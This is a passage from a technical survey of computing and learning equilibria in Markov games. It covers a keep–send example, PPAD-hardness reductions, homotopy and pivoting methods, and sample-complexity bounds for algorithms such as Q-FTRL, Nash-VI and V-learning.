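If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, which is worth 9 from state 1, compared with 4 for keeping. If player 1 always sends, player 2 also prefers to send, which is worth about 5.14 instead of 4. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing by sending and prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 also prefers to keep. Therefore, no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium.

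In the only stationary equilibrium both players randomise, so each must be indifferent between the two actions. Keeping forever gives player 1 a value of 4 in state 1. Sending must give the same value, so state 2 must be worth 4/0.75 = 16/3 to player 1. In state 2, player 1 expects 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends, so player 2 must send with probability 5/12 to make the average 16/3. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

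Value iteration never converges to these policies. Starting from values of zero, it soon enters a cycle of five rounds, in which the preferred actions of players 1 and 2 are keep–send, keep–keep, keep–keep, send–keep and send–send. After each keep–send round, player 1's values in the two states differ by exactly 1 and player 2's are equal. The next choices depend only on these differences, so the cycle repeats forever.

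The cycle is itself an equilibrium if the players go through it in reverse order, with policies that depend on the time step. Depending on the point in the cycle, player 1's expected return from state 1 is between 5.19 and 6.82, and player 2's from state 2 is between 4.28 and 4.71, compared with 4 for each in the stationary equilibrium.

Even correct state-action values would not determine the equilibrium. A state-action value is what a player expects after a given action if everyone follows the equilibrium from then on. In state 1, player 1's two values are both 4, so player 1 is willing to randomise, but the values don't give the probability of each action. If player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and player 1's reward when player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25, player 2's equilibrium probability of sending changes from 5/12 to 1/2, but all eight state-action values stay the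 same. An algorithm that stores only these values therefore cannot distinguish the two games.

### When Nash Q-learning converges

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash Q-learning, published in its full form in 2003, is value iteration adapted to learning from play. Each player keeps estimates of everyone's state-action values for every joint action. After a step from s to s′ with joint action a, the player replaces Qᵢ(s, a) by

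(1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ NashQᵢ(s′) ],

where α is the learning rate and NashQᵢ(s′) is player i's payoff in an equilibrium of the stage game built from the current estimates at s′.

The convergence proof requires the players to try every joint action in every state infinitely often, with suitably decreasing learning rates. It also requires one of two conditions on the stage games:

- Every stage game has a joint action or mixed strategy that gives all players their highest possible payoff, and the updates use it.
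- Every stage game has an equilibrium in which each player would benefit if anyone else deviated, and the updates use that.

Under the first condition, the players' interests coincide at the best outcome, so the update takes a maximum as in a single-player game. Under the second, the update behaves like the minimax value of a zero-sum game. Both operations preserve the contraction. But the same condition must hold in every stage game that arises during learning, including those built from early, inaccurate estimates, and nobody can check this in advance.

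The keep–send game violates the requirement because value iteration keeps switching the stage game in state 1 between the two conditions. When player 1 prefers to send, player 2 also prefers that player 1 send, and the stage game satisfies the first condition. When player 1 prefers to keep, player 2 would gain if player 1 deviated, and the stage game satisfies the second.

Hu and Wellman tested the method on two small grid games in which two players try to reach goals without colliding. Both games violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, which has unique equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three sets of equilibrium values.

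### Stationary equilibria are PPAD-complete

Two papers from 2022 settled how hard it is to find an approximate stationary equilibrium. Deng and colleagues prove that it is PPAD-complete to find policies from which no player can gain more than 1/L in any state by deviating, where L is a whole number in the input. Each extra digit in L makes the allowed error about ten times smaller, so the error can be exponentially small in the length of the input. PPAD-hardness carries over from one-shot games. To show that the problem is in PPAD, they use their continuous map on policies, whose fixed points are the equilibria. A policy that the map moves by no more than a certain multiple of ε² is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and finding such a policy reduces to PPAD's path-following problem.

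The upper bound is not obvious, because a player's value is not a concave function of that player's own policy. The probabilities chosen in different states multiply each other, and finding equilibria in general games with such payoffs may be harder than PPAD. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows why Markov games are easier. If a player gradually shifts probability from one action to another in a single state, the player's value moves in only one direction and at a bounded rate. As in any Markov decision process, a policy is also a best response if no change in a single state can improve it.

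Since an equilibrium always exists, finding one is unlikely to be NP-hard. Deng and colleagues note that it could be NP-hard only if NP = coNP. Finding a particular kind of equilibrium can still be hard. For example, deciding whether a Markov game has a deterministic equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The problem is also PPAD-hard for turn-based games. This doesn't follow from the hardness of one-shot games, because a turn-based game with only one state is trivial. Jin and colleagues proved it for games where the number of players can grow with the input, even if each player controls a single state and has nonzero rewards in at most four states. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, reduced the number of players to two. Both proofs hold for some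 unspecified constant error. Hansen and Nie give an explicit bound, showing that with γ = 1/2, rewards between 0 and 1, and values multiplied by 1−γ, the problem is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006.

### A logic gate made of states

Hansen and Nie start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits that may contain loops. Each wire must carry 0, 1 or an undetermined value. A NOT gate reverses a 0 or a 1, and an OR gate works as usual, but neither restricts its output if its inputs are undetermined. Setting every wire to "undetermined" would therefore satisfy all the NOT and OR gates. The third type of gate, PURIFY, prevents this because at least one of its two outputs must be 0 or 1 even when its input is undetermined. If its input is 0 or 1, it copies that value to both outputs.

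In the game, each wire becomes a state with actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 represents the wire's value. A probability of at most 0.049 counts as 0, a probability of at least 0.931 counts as 1, and anything between is undetermined. The players alternate. When one player chooses action 1 in a wire's state, the other receives a reward of 1. Players receive nothing in the states they control.

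To build a NOT gate with input u and output v, suppose player 2 controls u and player 1 controls v. In v, action 1 gives player 1 a fixed reward, after which nobody receives anything. This reward can be 0.65, which is worth 0.1625 after discounting and scaling. Action 0 leads to u, where player 1 receives 1 if player 2 chooses action 1, which happens with probability p. This is worth p/4, and all later rewards add at most 1/12.

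If u carries 0, action 0 is worth at most 0.096, so player 1 prefers action 1. If u carries 1, action 0 is worth at least 0.232, so player 1 prefers action 0. In both cases, the worse action is worth at least 0.066 less than the better one. If player 1 chose the worse action with probability above 0.049, they would gain more than 0.003 by switching, which is over five times the permitted ε. So in any ε-Nash equilibrium, v carries the opposite of u.

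In an OR gate, action 1 leads to one of the two inputs at random, and action 0 leads to a fixed reward. A PURIFY gate consists of two copying states with different fixed rewards, so they switch from 0 to 1 at different input probabilities. An undetermined input can fall into the switching range of at most one output.

The keep–send game is like a circuit with two gates. Player 1's best response is to send exactly when player 2 does not, so player 1 acts as a NOT gate. Player 2's best response is to copy player 1. No definite values satisfy both gates, so both players must randomise. With thousands of gates, it is difficult to work out which wires should have no definite value.

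*Pure-Circuit* (2022) introduced the circuit problem of the same name to obtain explicit error thresholds. The problem also made the reduction to two players much simpler. Daskalakis and colleagues had to rearrange their circuits with an elaborate colouring so that two players could share the gates. Pure-Circuit remains hard when the wires split into two groups and every gate has its inputs in one group and its outputs in the other, so each player can control one group.

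### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

Hansen and Nie also show that a two-player turn-based game with rational inputs always has a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities, and that finding one exactly is in PPAD. In their proof, they search for values instead of policies. In a state that player 1 controls, player 1's value is the highest that any action gives. Player 2's value depends on how player 1 randomises, so calculating it directly would mean multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown values. They avoid this by letting player 2's value be any number between the lowest and highest that player 1's optimal actions would give. Once the values are consistent, linear programming finds probabilities that produce them.

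In the keep–send game, player 2 is indifferent in state 2, so player 1's value there can be anything from 3 to 7. Consistency requires it to be 16/3, which means player 2 must send with probability 5/12. So the state values contain the information missing from the state-action values.

With three players, each state has two players whose values depend on the same probabilities, so choosing the values separately no longer works. In Hansen and Nie's examples with irrational equilibria, three players take turns either to end the game or to pass. A player who ends it receives 1, and the rewards to the other two depend on a whole number a. In the unique stationary equilibrium, everyone passes with the same probability, which involves √a. For a = 2 it is about 0.919. A fourth player can be given a choice between a fixed reward and a random one of many such games. Determining the better choice solves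 an instance of the square-root-sum problem, so finding an exact equilibrium with four players is at least as hard as that problem.

### Correlation does not help stationary policies

In one-shot games, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to find by linear programming, even when a Nash equilibrium is hard to find. But in a turn-based Markov game, only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a stationary Nash equilibrium, and computing either is PPAD-hard. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that no efficient learning algorithm can find such policies either, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

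This argument covers equilibria that hold from every state. If the condition applies only on average over the starting distribution, players may act badly in a small share of the states, which corresponds to a circuit with some violated gates. For this case, Daskalakis and colleagues had to assume the PCP for PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) states the conjecture as follows: approximate circuit problems remain PPAD-hard even if a solution may violate a fixed fraction of the gates. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, and *OpenAI Math Collection* lists the result as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD. Computing the weaker kind of stationary equilibrium is therefore also PPAD-hard, without further assumptions.

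### Policies that depend on time or history

The keep–send game, like turn-based games in general, has a simple equilibrium once policies can depend on the time step. With a finite horizon, backward induction picks the best action for the player whose turn it is, and any way of breaking ties gives an equilibrium. These equilibria can have different values, but this is not a problem here because the method does not rely on convergence.

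As in the zero-sum case, backward induction over about ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) steps is enough for a discounted game if values are multiplied by 1−γ. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, each player stores 461 policies. The method takes polynomial time if the effective horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the game.

| Problem | Stationary policies | Time-dependent policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, turn-based | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |
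| Nash, simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | PPAD-hard | Polynomial |

When players move simultaneously, Nash equilibria remain hard to compute even with time-dependent policies, because backward induction still has to solve a general-sum matrix game in every state. Coarse correlated equilibria do become easy to compute with time-dependent policies, because linear programming can find one in each of these matrix games. If the rules are unknown, the number of samples needed with many players is a separate difficulty.

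Policies that remember past play can support more equilibria, because players can punish each other for deviating. Littman and Peter Stone used such threats to find equilibria of two-player repeated games in polynomial time when players care about their long-run average payoff. Christian Borgs and colleagues later showed that the problem is again PPAD-hard for repeated games with three or more players.

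### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The results above depend on the assumption that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. They do not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each.

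ETH is false. OpenAI announced a disproof on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another the next day. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The saving is tiny. Ignoring constants, a million variables reduce the exponent by about 3%.

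The best lower bounds for approximate equilibria of one-shot games are not based on PPAD-hardness. For two players and a fixed ε, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that some ε-Nash equilibrium uses only about (log n)/ε² of each player's n actions. Trying all such combinations takes quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n). Aviad Rubinstein showed that this is nearly the best possible, assuming a hypothesis called PPAD-ETH. It states that PPAD's path problem takes time 2^(Ω̃(m)), where m is the length of the rule that describes the arrows.

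The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller by a factor polylogarithmic in n. A fast 3-SAT algorithm speeds up the path problem, since a 3-SAT formula of proportional length can express that a point is the end of a path. But *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that PPAD-ETH already permits a saving of this size, so Rubinstein's lower bound stands. Without the tilde, the hypothesis would now be false. The paper also extends the lower bound to every ε below 1, for payoffs between 0 and 1, if the number of players is a large enough constant.

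Other lower bounds are also written with a tilde. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) relies on a conjecture that combines PCP for PPAD with PPAD-ETH. OpenAI's PCP theorem increases the problem's size only by logarithmic factors, so this conjecture now follows from PPAD-ETH alone.

One family of results, on ε-Nash equilibria with a nearly maximal total payoff, did rest on ETH itself. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding these equilibria would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(√n) steps, far faster than the new algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which they show is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps for any δ > 0. This hypothesis also rules out the polynomial-time algorithm, and it gives a quasipolynomial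 lower bound of N^((log N)^(1−δ)) for a game of size N, with a slightly smaller exponent than under ETH.

Markov games with many states are harder than two-player one-shot games. For any fixed ε, a quasipolynomial algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game. But a quasipolynomial algorithm for approximate stationary equilibria of Markov games at ε = 0.0005 would make every problem in PPAD solvable in quasipolynomial time, which would refute PPAD-ETH.

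### Homotopy methods

Economists compute stationary equilibria of general-sum games and often want more than one. A homotopy method starts from a game with a known equilibrium, gradually deforms it into the game of interest, and follows the equilibrium as the game changes.

In the A/B game, the path starts at t = −2, where B–B is the only equilibrium. It follows B–B up to t = 1, beyond which that equilibrium no longer exists. The path then turns back and follows the mixed equilibrium down to t = −1, where it turns again and follows A–A up to t = 2. A method that only increases t gets stuck at the first turn. Homotopy methods instead measure progress by distance along the path and allow t to decrease. Each step moves a short way along the tangent and then corrects the error with Newton's method.

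Jean-Jacques Herings and Ronald Peeters developed a method of this kind for Markov games in 2004. All players start with the same belief about how the others will play, and each computes a best response to it. The deformation then gradually shifts weight from this belief to the others' actual policies. The equilibrium conditions have kinks because each action either has probability zero or is optimal. To smooth them out, the method uses one variable z to express both an action's probability and how far its value falls below the best action's, for example as max(0, z)² and max(0, −z)². Herings and Peeters proved that in almost all games, a unique path leads from the initial belief to a stationary equilibrium, and the number of stationary equilibria is odd.

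This guarantee puts no useful limit on the path's length. Finding the end of any path is enough to solve a PPAD problem, but a homotopy must find the end of the path it is following, which Deng and colleagues note is PSPACE-complete. Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani showed that this difficulty affects real methods, since computing the equilibrium that such a homotopy selects is PSPACE-complete even for one-shot games.

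The computation needed for each step also grows quickly with the size of the game. A game with N players, S states and A actions per player in each state has NS(A+1) unknown probabilities and values. Two players with 100 states and five actions have 1,200 unknowns, and solving one dense linear system of this size takes on the order of a billion operations. A path may need thousands of steps. In many economic models each state leads to only a few others, so most entries of the system are zero and specialised solvers are much faster.

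Ron Borkovsky, Ulrich Doraszelski and Yaroslav Kryukov published a practical guide to the homotopy method in 2010. Their homotopy changes a parameter of the economic model itself, so every point on the path is an equilibrium of a game that might be of interest. David Besanko and others used this approach to study two firms whose production costs fall with experience, which they can also lose. Each firm has 30 levels of experience, so the game has 900 states, and for some parameter values it has as many as nine equilibria. Besanko and his coauthors also proved that Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire's iterative method, the standard one in economics, cannot converge to equilibria on the stretches where the path runs backwards. But a homotopy can also miss equilibria if they lie on a separate path or a closed loop.

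### Nonlinear programming

Jerzy Filar and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem in 1991. The unknowns are a stationary policy πᵢ and a value vᵢ(s) for every player and state. The program is

minimise Σ [ vᵢ(s) − rᵢ(s, π) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, π) vᵢ(s′) ], summed over players and states,
subject to vᵢ(s) ≥ rᵢ(s, a, π₋ᵢ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, π₋ᵢ) vᵢ(s′) for every player i, state s and action a of that player.

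The constraints ensure that vᵢ is at least the value player i could get from a best response. Averaging the constraints over player i's own actions shows that no term in the objective is negative. The objective is zero exactly when each vᵢ is player i's value under π and no player can improve on it by deviating, so π is an equilibrium.

The objective also bounds the error of an imperfect solution. If it equals d, no player can gain more than d/(1−γ) by changing strategy, from any state. In the keep–send game, if both players choose their actions by tossing a fair coin and the vᵢ are the best-response values, the objective is 0.4. The bound is then 1.6, while the largest actual gain is 0.5.

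The program multiplies policies by values, so it is not convex and may have local minima. A solver that stops at a positive objective has not found an exact equilibrium, although one always exists. Restarting from another point may help, but no fixed number of restarts is guaranteed to be enough.

For two-player one-shot games, stopping early still gives a useful guarantee. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategies until no small change helps. They then adjust the strategies to get an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε about 0.3393, for payoffs between 0 and 1. Later refinements have lowered ε to about 0.3095, which Deng, Li and colleagues report as the best polynomial-time guarantee. Rubinstein shows that, under PPAD-ETH, no polynomial-time method exists for small constant ε.

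### Pivoting

Pivoting methods also follow a path, but theirs is made of straight segments, so they can compute an exact equilibrium in finitely many steps. The best known is the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player one-shot games. In equilibrium, every action must either have probability zero or be a best response. The algorithm drops this requirement for one action and moves from corner to corner of a region defined by linear constraints. With each move, one variable becomes positive and another drops to zero. Without degenerate ties, there is only one way to continue, and the path can end only where the dropped requirement holds again.

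The Lemke–Howson algorithm is often fast in practice, but Savani and von Stengel constructed games in which the number of steps is exponential in the number of actions, whichever action the algorithm starts with. The algorithm also needs an equilibrium with rational probabilities, because each point it visits solves linear equations with rational coefficients. It therefore doesn't extend directly to general Markov games, which may have only irrational equilibria, although some classes, such as two-player single-controller games, do have rational ones.

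Two-player turn-based games are another such class. Hansen and Nie's conditions on the values involve only sums, multiplication by constants, maxima and minima, so they are piecewise linear. In the keep–send game, for instance, each player may use either action alone or both, which gives nine combinations. Only the one where both players randomise is consistent. With 50 two-action states there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 700 billion trillion, which is too many to check. A more general pivoting method, Lemke's algorithm, could in principle find an equilibrium without enumerating them. Hansen and Nie leave open whether a version of it would work well in practice.

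## Learning equilibria from a simulator or from play

The algorithms so far take every reward and transition probability as input. When these numbers are unknown, an algorithm has to estimate the game from samples, and collecting the samples may take far more resources than the computation. In this section, S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Bounds described as "of order" some expression omit constant and logarithmic factors.

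### Sampling every joint action

The simplest way to use a simulator is the plug-in method from the first section. It samples each pair of state and joint action N times, solves the empirical game built from the observed frequencies, and uses the resulting policies in the real game.

Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved that for discounted zero-sum games this takes a total number of samples of order

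SAB / ((1−γ)³ε²).

They treat the rewards as known, because learning them takes fewer samples than learning the transitions. With 100 states, 50 actions per player, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1,000 samples for each of 250,000 combinations of state and joint action, or 250 million in total. Values in this game can be as high as 10, so ε = 1 is a tenth of the range.

The proof starts by fixing a pair of policies and comparing its value in the two games. The two values differ by a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path of play, each being the gap between the true and the estimated average value of the next state. Values range up to 1/(1−γ), so an average over N samples is off by roughly 1/((1−γ)√N). Adding up these errors over the effective horizon gives 1/((1−γ)²√N), which is 100/√N for γ = 0.9. On this estimate, an error of 1 would require 10,000 samples per joint action.

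Zhang and colleagues reduce this to 1,000 by using the fact that the value of the next state can't be highly uncertain at every step. The variances of the individual steps, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1/(1−γ)², or 100 in the example. If ten steps share this variance equally, each has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the errors add up to about 32/√N instead of 100/√N.

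Standard bounds on sampling error apply only to a value function chosen before the samples arrive, but here the value function comes from the same samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore construct an auxiliary game for each state s and joint action (a, b), in which that joint action gives a reward u and leaves play in s. The auxiliary game doesn't depend on the samples for that joint action, and for the right u it has the same equilibrium values as the empirical game. The standard bounds apply to each u on a fine grid, and making them hold for the whole grid at once adds only a logarithmic factor.

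Planning uses the transition probabilities only to compute the average value of the next state, so the method doesn't need to learn them accurately. In a game with 10,000 states, 1,000 samples of a joint action leave at least 9,000 next states with an estimated probability of zero, but they still estimate the average value well.

The theorem requires ε to be at most 1/√(1−γ), which is about 3.2 for γ = 0.9. Its guarantee for policies, though not for values, also requires a "smooth" planner, whose policies change only slightly when the values of the empirical game change slightly. An ordinary planner may switch from one action to another when their values cross, which makes it harder to separate the policy from the samples that produced it. Without a smooth planner, Zhang and colleagues use policies that are greedy with respect to the estimated values. This can multiply the error by about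 2/(1−γ), so their bound increases to order SAB/((1−γ)⁵ε²), a hundred times as many samples for γ = 0.9.

Cui and Yang (2020) seem to go too far in *Minimax Sample Complexity for Turn-based Stochastic Game* when they object that smooth planning is computationally intractable. One of Zhang and colleagues' constructions solves the empirical game in the usual way, then solves one more matrix game per state with a small bonus for randomising. The bonus makes the solution unique and smooth, and standard convex optimisation methods can find it.

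### Turn-based games

A turn-based game has no joint actions to sample. With 100 states and 50 actions in each, there are only 5,000 combinations of state and action. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, gave an algorithm that uses a number of samples of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

for ε below 1. It adapts a version of Q-learning, which updates estimates of state-action values after each sample, so that the estimates move in only one direction. Its running time is nearly proportional to the number of samples, and it stores only about SA numbers.

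No algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. A Markov decision process is a turn-based game in which one player has no influence, so a known lower bound of this form for decision processes also applies to turn-based games. A second player therefore doesn't make learning substantially harder in the worst case.

Cui and Yang showed that the plug-in method achieves the same bound with any planner that solves the empirical game exactly. They add a small random amount to every reward, which almost certainly leaves a gap between the best and second-best actions in every state. Slight changes to the game then don't change the optimal policy, so smoothness is unnecessary. Their result also covers every ε up to 1/(1−γ), the whole range of values. If the original game already has a gap of Δ, about SA/((1−γ)³Δ²) samples are enough to find the exact equilibrium.

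### Why sampling every joint action is wasteful

In a two-player simultaneous-move game with 50 actions per player, each stage game has 2,500 entries. Checking whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium takes only 100 numbers, namely the average payoff of each row against player 2's strategy and of each column against player 1's. If no row or column improves on the current payoff, neither player can gain by deviating. But the algorithm has to estimate these averages before it has found the equilibrium strategies.

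Online learning solves this problem by estimating the averages and improving the strategies at the same time. Suppose two players play a matrix game repeatedly and adjust their strategies after each round. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always using the best single action in hindsight. If both players' average regret is at most ε, player 1 can't earn more than the average payoff plus ε against player 2's average strategy, and player 2 can't hold player 1's average strategy below the average payoff minus ε. The players' possible gains from deviating from their average strategies therefore sum to at most 2ε.

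Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, apply this idea to games with a finite horizon H, whose rules may differ from step to step. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, works backwards from the last step. At each step it runs K rounds, and in each round every player i does the following in every state:

1. For each of its own actions, draw the other players' actions from their current policies and call the simulator once.
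2. Add the reward to the estimated value of the next state, and average the result into a running estimate Q(s, aᵢ) for that action.
3. Choose new action probabilities in proportion to exp(η Q(s, aᵢ)), where η controls how strongly the policy favours better actions.

After K rounds, the algorithm averages the policies from all rounds, with more weight on recent ones, and moves back to the previous step. It also estimates each player's value in every state and adds a bonus for sampling error, so that with high probability the estimate is at least what a best response could earn.

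Each round takes S(A+B) samples per step, and a number of rounds of order H³/ε² is enough. The total is therefore of order

H⁴S(A+B)/ε².

With 100 states and 50 actions per player, S(A+B) is 10,000, while SAB is 250,000. For H = 10 and ε = 1, Q-FTRL's formula gives 100 million samples. Its policies depend only on the state and the time step, and its sample bound holds for every ε up to H.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε². If player 2's actions have no effect, player 1 faces a decision process with A actions, for which the lower bound is of order H⁴SA/ε². Exchanging the players' roles gives H⁴SB/ε². Since A+B is at most twice max(A, B), Q-FTRL is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors.

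However, those logarithms are not small. Q-FTRL's theorem includes the fourth power of a logarithm, which is more than 180,000 in this example if the failure probability is 1%. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has a single logarithm, of about 22. The factor of 25 between SAB and S(A+B) therefore describes how the numbers of samples grow, and the theorems don't guarantee that Q-FTRL needs fewer samples at this size.

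One can run Q-FTRL on a discounted game by cutting the game off after a few effective horizons. Compared with the plug-in method, treating every step separately multiplies the number of samples by about 1/(1−γ), while the better dependence on the number of actions divides it by AB/(A+B), which is 25 in the example. Ignoring logarithms, Q-FTRL therefore needs fewer samples than the plug-in method for γ = 0.9, where the extra factor is 10, but more for γ = 0.99, where it is 100.

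The plug-in method's samples also don't depend on the rewards, so they can be reused if the rewards change. Preparing for M different reward functions increases the number of samples needed only by a factor of about log M. Zhang and colleagues prove that any algorithm that samples before seeing the rewards needs on the order of SAB/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, so the plug-in method is optimal for this task. Q-FTRL saves samples by concentrating on the actions that opponents currently favour, which depend on the rewards.

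### Exploring by optimism

Without a simulator, an algorithm can sample a state only by reaching it. In the first section's 20-state corridor, random play needs about a million attempts to reach the far end, but an algorithm that explores deliberately needs far fewer.

The standard approach is optimism, which assumes that an unfamiliar action is as good as the data allow. In a zero-sum game, this requires an upper and a lower estimate of player 1's value. Player 1 aims for a high upper estimate and player 2 for a low lower estimate. A joint action that nobody has tried has an upper estimate of H and a lower estimate of 0, so it looks attractive to both players. In the corridor, optimistic players return to the edge of the explored part and try new actions there. The number of attempts then grows polynomially with the corridor's length instead of doubling with each extra state.

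*Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) gave the first guarantees of this kind for general zero-sum Markov games. Its algorithm, VI-ULCB, recomputes the upper and lower estimates by backward induction after every episode and plays an equilibrium based on them. It needs on the order of H⁴S²AB/ε² episodes. Player 1 uses the upper estimates and player 2 the lower ones, so their payoffs in a stage game no longer add up to zero. The algorithm then has to solve general-sum matrix games, which is PPAD-complete. The paper also gives an algorithm that explores first and exploits afterwards. This one runs in polynomial time but has a worse regret bound, which grows as T^(2/3) over T steps instead of √T.

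Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020) removed this obstacle in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. Their algorithm, Nash-VI, computes a coarse correlated equilibrium of each stage game by linear programming. During training the players have to coordinate through a shared random signal, which is easy when one program controls both. At the end, each player keeps only its own action probabilities, and in a zero-sum game these still form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

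Nash-VI also needs fewer episodes, of order

H³SAB/ε²

when ε is small. Part of the improvement comes from an extra bonus proportional to the difference between the upper and lower estimates at the next step. This bonus allows the usual bonus for sampling error to be much smaller and removes a factor of S. A second term in the bound, of order H³S²AB/ε, is larger than the main one until ε falls below about 1/S. With 100 states, the main term therefore takes over only at an accuracy of about 0.01.

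The difference between the two estimates at the start bounds the sum of the players' possible gains from deviating. Nash-VI outputs the policies from the episode in which this difference was smallest, so it doesn't need a separate procedure to find the best policies it has played.

Liu and colleagues also designed a version that explores without seeing any rewards. For small ε, it needs on the order of H⁴SAB/ε² episodes, after which an ordinary planner can solve the game for many reward functions. As with a simulator, the factor AB is unavoidable when the rewards are not seen during exploration.

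Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, replace optimism with random sampling. Before each episode, each player draws a complete game at random from those that fit the data, with more plausible games more likely, and plays an equilibrium policy of that game. This avoids constructing upper and lower estimates. Over K episodes, player 1's expected shortfall from the equilibrium value is at most

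37HS√(ABHK log(SABHK)),

whatever the opponent does. The average shortfall falls below ε after a number of episodes of order H³S²AB/ε², a factor of S more than Nash-VI's main term. Their result also guarantees less, because a small shortfall does not imply a small Nash gap. In matching pennies, a player who always chooses heads against an opponent who tosses a fair coin has no expected shortfall, but a different opponent could win every round.

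### V-learning

Nash-VI estimates a value for every joint action, so the number of episodes it needs grows with AB. V-learning avoids this by storing only one value per state and time step. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) introduced V-learning for zero-sum games, along with a version of Nash Q-learning that needs order H⁵SAB/ε² episodes.

 

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, refined the method and extended it to many players. Each player observes only the state, its own action and its own reward. After each step of play, it does three things:

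1. It adds the reward to its current estimate of the next state's value, plus a bonus for exploration.
2. It moves its value estimate for the current state and time step towards this total.
3. It passes the result to a bandit algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities there.

A bandit algorithm learns which action to take using only the outcomes of the actions it took. V-learning runs one for every combination of state and time step. Each must be an adversarial bandit algorithm, which keeps regret low for any sequence of payoffs, because an action's payoff doesn't follow a fixed distribution. The payoff changes as the opponent learns and as both players improve at later time steps.

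For the same reason, old observations are less useful than new ones. On the t-th visit to a state, V-learning gives the new observation a weight of (H+1)/(H+t). With H = 10, the hundredth visit counts for 10% of the estimate, compared with 1% in an ordinary average.

If both players run V-learning independently in a zero-sum game, they find an ε-Nash equilibrium after a number of episodes of order

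H⁵S·max(A, B)/ε².

The lower bound is of order H³S·max(A, B)/ε² episodes. In the main terms, V-learning exceeds it by a factor of H² and Nash-VI by a factor of min(A, B), so V-learning needs fewer episodes only if min(A, B) exceeds H². If each player has 50 actions, this holds for H = 7 but not for H = 10.

V-learning's output policy is awkward to use because the player has to store its policies from the whole of training. At each step, the player randomly selects an earlier visit to the current state, plays the policy it had then, and continues from that episode's records. Jin and colleagues also give a version for zero-sum games in which value estimates never rise. This version outputs a policy that depends only on the state and the time step, but the players have to exchange some information about their last updates.

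### What a simulator saves

The table gives each bound as a number of individual samples or steps of play, with H steps per episode. The last column gives the coefficient of 1/ε² for 100 states, 50 actions per player and H = 10. It omits constants, logarithms and Nash-VI's second term. For the plug-in method, H is the effective horizon. The plug-in bound has one factor of H fewer than Nash-VI's because the rules of a discounted game are the same at every step.

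| Method | Access | Order of samples or steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, discounted game | Simulator | H³SAB/ε² | 250 million |
| Q-FTRL | Simulator | H⁴S(A+B)/ε² | 100 million |
| Nash-VI | Play | H⁴SAB/ε² | 2.5 billion |
| V-learning | Play | H⁶S·max(A, B)/ε² | 5 billion |
| Lower bound, finite horizon | Either | H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε² | 50 million |

The lower bound is the same with and without a simulator, so these results don't prove that learning from play inherently takes more samples. A simulator lets Q-FTRL finish learning the last step in every state before moving to the previous one, so its estimates of later values no longer change. An algorithm that learns from play can't work in this order, because the states it reaches late in an episode depend on what the players do earlier. V-learning has to learn all steps at once, and its extra factor of H² comes partly from using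 estimates that are still changing.

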